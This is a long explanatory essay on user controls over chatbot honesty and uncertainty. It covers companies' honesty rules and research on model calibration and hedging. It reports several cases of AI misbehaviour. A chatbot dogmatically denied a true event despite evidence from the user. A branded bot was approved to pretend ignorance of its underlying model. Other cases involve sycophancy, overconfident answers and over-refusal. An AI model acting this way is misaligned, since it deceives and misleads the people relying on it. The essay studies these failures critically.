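Still others put numeric settings in their instructions. One user defined a verbosity scale from 1 to 3, which a model can follow because the user explained in words what each number means. Another wrote "temperature: 0.2" for coding tasks. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The software that runs the model sets it, so typing a number into the instructions doesn't change it.

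Users pass such instructions around because they trust whoever posted them, and rarely because anyone has tested them. One instruction told the model to reply "I don't know" about anything after its knowledge cutoff in September 2021. With the right date, that instruction could have prevented Earp's argument with ChatGPT. But someone who copied it from Reddit into a newer model would be asking it to withhold years of information it had.

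### What the companies had written, and what was missing

Clark and colleagues also audited OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Two annotators read each company's latest model card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests), release notes and recent blog posts, and marked every passage about any of the ten challenges. They also read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave.

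OpenAI's documents mentioned all ten challenges. They gave detail on when to refuse and on not changing position just to agree with the user, but little on how to verify citations or handle questions that depend on culture. Anthropic's documents discussed sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, but had little on hedging or the range of viewpoints. Both companies let users write instructions in ordinary language, but neither offered dedicated settings for uncertainty, citations or balance, or any way to confirm that the model had followed an instruction.

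The comparison between the two companies isn't quite fair, because the Model Spec states intended behaviour and the annotators had no equivalent document from Anthropic. They also counted mentions, so they credited OpenAI with attention to frame-dependence for remarking that "context matters", which commits the company to very little. The findings about missing controls don't have this weakness, but they describe products from early 2025, when the current models were GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

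To fill the gaps, Clark and colleagues proposed four additions to the interface:

1. structured settings for things like citations, uncertainty and diversity of perspectives, which persist between sessions;
2. annotations that show how the user's preferences influenced a response;
3. personalization that learns from the user's behaviour and suggests changes to her settings, while leaving her in control;
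4. guidance and examples that explain the trade-offs between settings.

They didn't build this interface or test it on anyone, but the list is a convenient yardstick for what has changed since.

### The controls in late 2026

Structured settings now exist, but mostly for tone and formatting. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the options More, Default and Less. There is no such menu for how readily ChatGPT guesses or how many sides of a dispute it presents. The October entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announce locked chats, slides and new voices, but no setting for uncertainty or viewpoints. That month ChatGPT also gained the ability to choose automatically between text, visuals and interactive elements, which leaves another decision about presentation to the system by default.

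Users of all three major chatbots still have to write instructions about uncertainty and viewpoints in their own words. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends custom instructions for the user's role, tone and preferred formats, and for "guardrails" such as asking for clarification. Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* allows up to 1,000 instructions, and its examples cover role, tone, content and format. A user can add "tell me when specialists disagree", but the companies' examples don't suggest doing so.

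Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions, instructions for a single project, and styles that set tone and format. Project instructions partly solve the problem of the nurse at the pub quiz, because she could keep strict instructions in a project for work and looser ones everywhere else.

Users have gained more control over sources than over anything else. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a user who wants a long, documented report can limit the search to websites she names, or give those sites more weight while still searching the rest of the web. She can edit the research plan before it starts, and afterwards see the sources used and a history of the work. This comes close to what Clark and colleagues had in mind, but OpenAI recommends ordinary chat or search for quick questions, and people probably check those answers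 least. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Add ability for users to include trusted reference websites*, a user asks for a general setting that would make ChatGPT favour sites such as PubMed, a database of medical research.

Google has done something similar for its search engine. In May 2026, Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced that AI-written search answers would highlight websites a user had marked as preferred. Android Authority reports that these sites carry a "Preferred" badge in the list of links. The badge helps users find a source they trust, but it doesn't show that the answer relied on that source more than on the others.

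### Can a user tell whether the system complied?

The companies have made some progress here since the audit. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a Sources panel may appear below a response and list the custom instructions, saved memories or past chats that contributed to it, though it may not show every factor. The version of Gemini for office software has a similar panel. In the Gemini app, a label can show that a reply used the user's saved information, but Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label is occasionally wrong. Anthropic's guide to personalization describes no equivalent for Claude.

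These panels show at most that an instruction played some part in producing the reply, not that the reply complies with it. If a user has asked for a warning whenever the model's confidence is below 90 percent, the panel can list her instruction below a reply that should have included a warning but didn't.

A user can easily see whether a model followed some of her preferences, such as leaving out emojis or including links. But the preferences that most affect what she believes tend to be the hardest for her to check. She would need to know how sure the model was of each claim to check that it warned her at the right times. She would also need to know the main positions in a dispute to check that it covered them, and if she already knew them, she might not have asked.

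For a while Google offered a more direct check on Gemini's answers. *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that ran a web search on the statements in a reply. It highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content, and in orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The newer *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes only a Sources button, which doesn't appear on every response.

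Even a diligent user may not know which of her preferences the model applied. OpenAI says that a saved memory can override the personality she has chosen for ChatGPT. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examines how ChatGPT's answers change with the political leanings it infers from custom instructions and memory. It notes that OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects memories from past chats. So her past conversations may set some of the terms on which she is told things, without her choosing them. Clark and colleagues wanted the system to suggest changes to a user's settings, which would at least let her refuse them.

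Sometimes a user's stored preferences don't apply at all. In April, OpenAI (2026) introduced "Fast answers", quick replies to common factual questions such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls. These replies don't draw on memory or past chats. A user who told ChatGPT to remember that she wants a source for every fact might not get one for these questions unless she turns the feature off.

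Researchers can check compliance better than users can, because they can send the same instruction with hundreds of questions and count the failures. *Offscript* (2025) follows up the work of Clark and colleagues with an automated audit of whether models obey custom instructions, and it reuses their Reddit examples. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, "preference adherence" rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent with the new memory system of 2026. If the figure means what it appears to mean, the new system still failed to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time. The figure also isn't broken down by type of preference, so a user can't tell whether the system follows requests to express uncertainty more or less often than requests for vegetarian recipes.

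### Choosing well

Guidance about trade-offs has probably made the least progress of the four proposals, although the other settings depend on it. A user could not tell from the label "caution" whether a control changed how often the model was wrong or only how often its answers included "perhaps". A model that is told to drop its disclaimers, and does so, will sound surer but be wrong just as often.

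A useful control would show, for each subject, how many errors each setting avoided and how many right answers it withheld. The developer would have to measure these results, so the model needs a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

Nobody has yet shown that people given such figures would choose well. Some would choose badly, and many would probably never open the menu, so the developer would still have to decide how the model should answer them.

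## The view that a common standard should bind every answer

Most users never change a model's settings, so the developer's defaults already set a standard for most of its answers. One view is that part of this standard should apply to everyone, including users who would rather switch it off.

The most obvious argument for a common standard is that users who never change a setting are protected only by the defaults. Another is that to decide how much error to accept on a subject, a user needs some idea of how often the model gets it wrong, and the less she knows about the subject, the worse her guess will be. Someone who had never heard of Machado, for example, had no reason to want stricter settings for Venezuelan politics.

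A user's settings can affect other people too. If the student from the earlier example tells her seminar that Machado hadn't won the Nobel, she will probably leave out that the model was only 60 percent sure. Her classmates never agreed to her settings. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same can happen on a much larger scale. It cites an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9 percent of US news articles. It also describes a hypothetical system that, while compiling a report on market sentiment, finds a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report.

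These arguments don't all justify a binding rule. Inertia is a reason to choose defaults carefully, but someone who deliberately turns off a warning has made a choice. Harm to others is a better reason for a rule that users can't turn off. None of the arguments has much to do with length, tone or formatting. The most plausible version of the view is therefore a minimum standard of honesty, with users free to set everything beyond it.

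### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because it wanted models to use good judgement where their instructions run out, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The document now has five core values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like it.

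OpenAI (2025) set out detailed rules on lying in an earlier edition, from October 2025. By default, the model shouldn't intentionally say anything untrue, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands. It should be open about its confidence and its limits, especially where a reasonable user would be surprised. The rules also cover white lies, so if a man who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model shouldn't say it is sure she will. Made-up statistics for a satirical article don't count as lies, because the user who asked for them doesn't expect them to be true.

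In that edition, the rule against lying was a default that explicit instructions could override, even if they didn't come from the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect or say it doesn't know if anyone asks which model it runs on. When a customer asks, OpenAI approves of Fred replying that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. The company has lowered the standard of honesty without the customer's agreement.

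The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He says users can still explicitly override any principle set at the user level (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about cases like Fred's. Anthropic says that honesty comes close to being one of the constitution's absolute constraints. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, including through white lies or true statements chosen to mislead. It should also be calibrated about its confidence and share relevant information by default. A company that builds on Claude can give it another name and have it decline to reveal which model it is. But Claude shouldn't deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under Anthropic's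 rules, Fred could have declined to answer but couldn't have pretended not to know.

Neither company's rule against lying would have helped Earp much, because a model can say something false without intending to deceive. A rule against sycophancy wouldn't have helped either. OpenAI's 2025 edition tells the model not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, and ChatGPT didn't change its stance to agree with Earp. It instead failed to meet the provisions about uncertainty, since it had no information about the previous October and should have told him so.

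Most of the checking is up to the companies themselves. In March 2026, two OpenAI employees published a test of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). It has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking scores the model's response in each conversation from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what compliance would mean. It scores each response five times, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7.

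GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. With 596 conversations, the two-point gap between the GPT-5 models could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading, which is awkward because it scored highest. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgements of sample responses. They warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight its conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the model.

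That test predates the October rewrite, and OpenAI says its models still don't fully reflect the Spec. Outside researchers can run their own tests because the rules are public. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates models against their developers' published specifications, reports that significant gaps remain.

Users can't demand much under either document, since neither provides a remedy for a dishonest answer. But under the 2026 Model Spec, if a user asks how her past chats or saved memories affected an answer, the model should tell her fully and accurately, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It should also distinguish what she said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't claim to have deleted something unless it knows that it has. She would still be relying on the model's own account.

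### The standard from Google's researchers

Marchal and her colleagues work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, but their standard covers any "epistemic AI agent", not only Google's. They use the term for a system that can look for knowledge without sustained human input and that changes the information other people rely on. They say such a system should be competent, falsifiable and epistemically virtuous.

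They want competence judged against agreed thresholds for each domain before widespread release, not only by a score on a general quiz, with experts supervising some of the tests. A model should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should be able to explain why a dispute exists, for example because data is lacking, and recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a fringe loudly disputes it. It also has to keep up with events. If it learns of a new pope, it should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views on issues where the pope matters. ChatGPT would probably have failed this requirement with Earp, since it treated an out-of-date picture of Machado's career as complete.

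A claim is falsifiable, in the usual sense, if some observation could show it to be wrong. ChatGPT's denial easily met that standard, because a Google search refuted it. Marchal and colleagues ask for more. They argue that users should be able to find out, on request, what evidence and tools a model used, how it chose its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. Those conditions would have helped Earp most. If ChatGPT's answer had included the caveat that it held only if Machado had won nothing since the training data ended, he could have settled the matter in one search.

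The researchers accept that a model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story it produced afterwards. They hope auditors will one day be able to check the account by examining the model's internal workings, but admit that the methods may not scale to the largest models.

Epistemic virtue covers truthfulness, humility about the limits of what one knows, and willingness to revise one's beliefs. The researchers judge a system by whether it reliably behaves in these ways, whatever its internal states, so they don't need to settle whether a model can be sincere. The willingness to revise is a useful addition to a rule against sycophancy. A tester could challenge a model's answer twice, once with a good source and once with only a complaint. A model that changes its answer both times is sycophantic, and one that never changes it is dogmatic. By Earp's account, ChatGPT was dogmatic,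 since it kept its answer despite both a newspaper and a screenshot.

### Records, signatures and sanctuaries

The researchers don't think better models will be enough, because human experts also depend on institutions such as peer review to keep them honest. They propose that each AI agent carry a secure digital credential listing its owner, version and main training data. Each piece of content would carry a signed record of who made it, with what tools and on whose authority. When one agent asks another for information, both would log the exchange, and if two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide between them.

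Such a record would show where a claim came from, but not whether it is true, because people can sign false statements too. It would mainly help people trace an error to its source and notice when ten apparently independent reports all come from the same rumour. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could also use these records for surveillance.

They also want libraries, universities and cultural organisations to maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. These would serve as a reference when AI-generated text has contaminated other sources. A sanctuary would be most useful for settled subjects. It would have helped with Machado's Nobel only if its curators had added the prize within three months, and a collection that changes that quickly is harder to vet.

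Public bodies would decide how much error is acceptable in areas like medicine and law, with experts, educators and community representatives taking part. The proposal also includes a public log of significant model updates and a process for retracting outputs found to be false. Retraction works well for an article that everyone can see, but a chatbot may give the same false answer in thousands of private conversations. A company would have to find and notify everyone who had received it, and the proposal doesn't explain how.

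### What the law requires and could require

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order about the language models that US federal agencies buy. It requires the models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

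The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies enforce the order through contracts and judge compliance largely from documents the vendor supplies. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The guidance also calls for a way for agency staff to report bad outputs. A member of the public who gets a false answer at home can't demand anything under the order.

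The order's requirement to be truthful is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for themselves. Its requirement to be neutral is more contentious, because the title refers to "woke AI" and the text cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The order gives no example from any other political position, which makes it a poor model for a standard that everyone is meant to accept.

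In 2024, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a much broader proposal, that the law should give providers of language models a duty to tell the truth. Their main concern is "careless speech", answers that sound plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. A single such answer may do little harm, but they argue that over time these answers damage science, education and the shared truths that a democratic society needs. They found that existing duties to tell the truth in European law are limited and mostly apply only to certain sectors, so they largely don't cover a general chatbot.

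Under a legal duty, companies would no longer be the final judges of whether they had met their own standards. The wording of the law would determine what users could demand. A right to compensation works when someone loses money. Cardiff University's *Philosophical Foundations for Chatbot Regulation* (2024), which argues that companies must be liable for what their AI systems produce, cites Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised. Earp, by contrast, lost a few minutes. Nobody would sue over that, even if it had happened to a million people, so a regulator that samples a model's answers would probably do more good than a right to damages. The Cardiff essay also proposes that customers should have access to a human being at no extra charge, which would give them someone to dispute an answer with.

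A duty that punished every false answer could also make models much less useful. Suppose a company earns 1 cent for each question its model answers and pays an average of $1 for each false answer. It makes money on a question only if the chance of error is below 1 percent, so it has an incentive to make the model decline all other questions. Many users would have been glad to get an answer marked as 90 percent certain. The old British libel law gave newspapers the same incentive to hold back claims that might be false.

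The law could avoid this by requiring reasonable care instead of perfect accuracy. A company would then be at fault if its model invented a reference or presented a guess as a certainty, but not if a clearly marked estimate turned out to be wrong. This fits the idea of careless speech, since a person can be careful and still be mistaken. Courts would have to decide how much testing is reasonable, as they already do for other products.

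### What users expect from a standard

Experts have written nearly all of these standards, and users of the models may care about other things. In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people about standards for language models and identified 68 criteria that users consider when judging whether a system respects their values. They then surveyed 379 people online about how they prioritise the standards and criteria in chatbots and similar applications.

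They conclude that transparent governance matters and that technical solutions need non-technical ones alongside them. This partly supports the institutions that the Google researchers propose, and it counts against a company that improves its model without telling anyone how it checks the model. The number of criteria also suggests that a short list of principles can leave out much of what users care about. But people's rankings of standards don't show whether they would want a standard to bind them when it conflicts with their preferences. Someone can sincerely rate accuracy highly and still turn off the warnings because they are annoying.

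### Who gets to decide

A common standard gives whoever writes it some power over what a great many people believe. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI to be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet OpenAI writes the Model Spec, which is the only source of what it calls root-level instructions, the ones no user or developer can override. A government that sets the standard has the same power and can enforce the standard by law.

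Defenders can reply that the power exists anyway. A developer has to train its model to answer in some way, and if it doesn't publish its rules, nobody outside can object to them. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new edition of its rulebook. That is better than secrecy, although OpenAI can ignore the replies. The researchers at Google would give the public a role in setting the thresholds, which answers the objection more directly, but somebody would still have to choose who takes part.

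The danger also depends on the kind of standard. Suppose five models each get one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, independently of one another. A user who asks all five and follows the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If the models all make the same mistakes, she will be wrong 10 percent of the time, and their agreement will give her false confidence. A standard that required every developer to treat the same sources as true would make the models more likely to share mistakes. Requiring models to show their sources and admit uncertainty would make mistakes easier to find without having that effect.

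Another objection is that reasonable people disagree about what counts as good evidence. In a land dispute, for example, one community may treat its elders' oral history as the best record, while a court gives more weight to written deeds. Marchal and colleagues accept that standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. They suggest that people who can't agree on those standards could still agree on procedures that would at least make AI systems transparent, accountable and open to revision. In the land dispute, a model could report what each kind of evidence supports and identify which one its conclusion relies on.

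This doesn't remove the disagreement entirely, because a model that has to recognise a scientific consensus despite vocal dissent needs a rule for whose dissent counts, and no procedure can supply one that everybody accepts. As a compromise, the researchers propose a small set of non-negotiable limits, such as refusing to produce content that incites violence or poses an immediate risk to public health. Within those limits, the model would add context that matters to society but leave the user in control. Someone who wants to explore flat-earth theory could do so, and would also learn that scientists have refuted it.

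Their limits are meant to prevent harm, but the same approach could work for honesty. The binding part should contain only rules that people with very different ideas of evidence could accept. It is hard to think of a reasonable tradition that lets a source invent references, hide that its information is a year old, or claim to be certain when it is guessing. A rule against false claims of certainty, however, is useful only if a model can tell when it is guessing.

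## Can a model say how sure it is?

The other proposals, from weighing a model's answer against one's own evidence to setting an error tolerance, also depend on a usable sign of when an answer is a guess. Researchers test models' confidence much as they would a weather forecaster's, by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives 200 answers and attaches a percentage to each. It marks 100 of them as 90 percent sure, and 70 of those are right. It marks the other 100 as 60 percent sure, and 60 of those are right. The usual summary of such results is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

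ECE = (100/200) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. The error doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, so researchers also subtract average accuracy from average confidence. Here the average confidence is 75 percent and the accuracy is 65 percent, so the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

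A model that attaches 80 percent confidence to every answer and is right 80 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero. But a user with time to check only 20 of its answers can't tell which to pick, because they all have the same confidence. She needs discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for a signal that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

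Two invented models, each right on 80 questions out of 100, show how far apart the two measures can be:

| | Confidence it attaches | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 percent to every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95 percent to right answers, 85 percent to wrong ones | 0.21 | 1 |

Model B is badly calibrated, but a user who learned that the answers it gives with "85 percent" confidence are always wrong could catch every error, while Model A's user can't catch any without checking the answers.

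Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. If a developer finds that answers marked 90 percent are right only 70 percent of the time, the service can display 70 instead. In the example with 200 answers, that would reduce the calibration error to zero. But the AUC would stay at about 0.55, because relabelling doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

### Token probabilities, percentages and hedges

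Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on such questions. The probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct after the first stage of training, when it had only learned to imitate text. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs.

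Token probabilities are harder to use when a model answers in its own words. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that the same answer can be worded in many ways, so its probability is split among too many wordings to add up. Reasoning causes another problem, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give C a very high probability at the next step, whether or not the reasoning was good.

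Researchers can get around the wording problem by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, though no single reply looked like a guess. This method requires ten or twenty replies for every one the user reads, so researchers mostly use it to evaluate signals that take less computation.

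The easiest way to get a confidence signal is to ask the model for a percentage. But the model generates that number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated percentages with token probabilities in three models and found similar calibration errors, with the stated percentages often slightly better. They caution that their models reasoned before answering, which inflates the token probabilities.

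Most users see hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely that", or no hedge at all, rather than either of these numbers. To test hedges, a researcher first has to give them a numerical meaning. She can use the confidence readers take a phrase to express, or measure how consistent the model's answers are when it uses that phrase.

### Too sure on hard questions

Michael and his co-authors preregistered their study, published in May 2026, by committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The sets included true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

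On average, the models were 88 percent confident in their chosen answers and right 79 percent of the time. But nearly all of them were underconfident on the easier science and reading questions, where they did very well, and they tended to be overconfident on the harder logic puzzles, where they averaged 58.6 percent. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

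These sets differed in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty directly. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the chance that its guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true chance for any guess, so the researchers could check each stated percentage separately. The models' average confidence was 34.2 percent for the 1-year margin, where the true chance was 9.6 percent, and 80.5 percent for the 20-year margin, where the true chance was 92 percent.

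The reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A score near 0 means confidence fell about as fast as the chance of success, and a score near 1 means it hardly fell. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.053. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, scored 0.996, so its confidence carried almost no information about how hard the question was.

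The hard-easy effect is a problem for users because they most need a warning on hard questions. The study may understate this problem. It kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the unusable answers were mostly to harder puzzles, the remaining puzzles were easier than the original set.

Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, reached a more positive conclusion, describing the confidence of the 20 models tested as well calibrated. The models answered 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams under three different prompts, producing 270,900 responses, each with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The most confident responses were right more than 90 percent of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

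The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that answers with higher confidence are more often right, which is evidence of discrimination. Godoy reports no calibration error that can be compared with Michael's figures. He also combined subjects of very different difficulty, with average accuracy of 93.9 percent in the human sciences and 62.7 percent in mathematics, so underconfidence in one could have cancelled overconfidence in the other. The exams are public and go back to 1981, so the models may have seen many of the answers in training. A model that has memorised an answer will usually be confident and right, which reveals little about its confidence on questions it has never seen.

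### What a hedge is worth

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' wording matches their underlying uncertainty. They gave 16 models questions from ten datasets. For each claim in a reply, they had another model rate how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. They then sampled 20 more replies to the same question and calculated how consistent these were with the claim. A reply is faithful if its scores for decisiveness and consistency are close.

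For example, a model might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and add that he was "possibly" born in 1961. Suppose the wording of the two claims scores 1.0 and 0.4 for decisiveness, and the repeated replies support them at rates of 1.0 and 0.9. The gap is 0 for the first claim and 0.5 for the second, where the model hedged on a date that it gave almost every time. The average gap is 0.25, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.75.

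The researchers' overall score gives equal weight to every level of consistency, so a model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. Without any instruction to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and many never hedged. Even with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, no model averaged above 0.62. The researchers then had a model write prompts that encourage a model to reflect on what it knows and how sure it is. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83 percent of the time.

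Methods for making numerical confidence match accuracy did not make models' wording more faithful, and some made it much less so. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with another. So a developer who has calibrated a model's percentages shouldn't assume that its wording is calibrated too.

A faithful answer can also be wrong. ChatGPT might well have repeated its denial to Earp in 20 fresh conversations, and its flat denial would then have scored as perfectly faithful on Liu and colleagues' measure. A model can repeat an out-of-date answer very consistently, so neither its wording nor its consistency will reveal this kind of error.

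The scores also depend on how human readers interpret the words. If a model used "perhaps" in its own way but always with the same meaning, a user could learn that meaning. Liu and Cohan (May 2026) tested this idea with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They defined the meaning of each hedge as the average consistency of the claims a model used it with. They then checked how well a meaning learned from some questions predicted the model's consistency on others.

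The predictions were off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points within a single dataset, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points across datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points within a dataset to 26 across datasets. How often GPT-5 was right when it said "probably" on one subject would therefore have been a poor guide to how often it was right on another.

Much of the apparent stability in the order of the hedges came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. In a stable order, if "I think" goes with higher consistency than "perhaps" in one dataset, it usually does in others too. When the researchers left out the no-hedge marker, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model's ranking stayed stable. Users of most of these models can therefore learn something from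 the presence or absence of a hedge, but not much from the model's choice of wording.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Steyvers and his co-authors showed in October 2025 that training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. They asked a model each training question ten times and noted how often its most common answer came up. They then measured how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state roughly that figure. For example, if answers that came up eight times in ten were right 60 percent of the time, the model learned to state about 60 percent confidence in them. After training, the model could give this figure in a single reply.

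These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini after it had trained on the first three kinds of question together:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
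| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On familiar kinds of question, the calibration error almost disappeared. The gains were much smaller in fields the model hadn't trained on. Calibration on common misconceptions got worse, possibly because the model can repeat a popular misconception in all ten samples, which makes agreement a poor guide to truth. An AUC of 0.63 in law means a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A lawyer who used the model's confidence to choose which answers to check would still miss many errors.

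The researchers also trained a version to state its rate of agreement without the step that linked agreement to accuracy. Its calibration was far worse, with an error of 0.31 instead of 0.04 on the academic questions, but its discrimination was just as good. This fits the point about relabelling, because the link to accuracy corrected the numbers, while the ability to rank answers came from the model's own consistency.

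The skill was also narrow. In a separate task, the model had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to give percentages didn't improve its choices, or vice versa. Training on both together worked better, raising the AUC to 0.79 in medicine and 0.66 in law. But Steyvers and colleagues tested only two models, and the combined training didn't make the second, from the Llama family, better at choosing between questions. A developer who wants to show users a percentage would have to test it separately on each subject.

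### When should a model decline?

Given a usable percentage, it takes only a little algebra to decide when a model should answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected value of answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

This is more than 0 when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). So the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that threshold.

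| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent |
| 9 | 90 percent |
| 19 | 95 percent |

A user can set *k* by asking how many right answers she would give up to avoid one wrong one. For a nurse checking doses, the number might be 19 or much higher. For someone at a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, it is 0, so the model should always guess. In the earlier example, the reporter's threshold of 90 percent makes *k* equal to 9, and the student's threshold of 50 percent makes it 1.

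Kalai and colleagues propose a form of words for tests that a user could also put in her custom instructions. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, because a mistake costs 9 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (They also suggest a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75 percent, but by their own formula it should be 3.)

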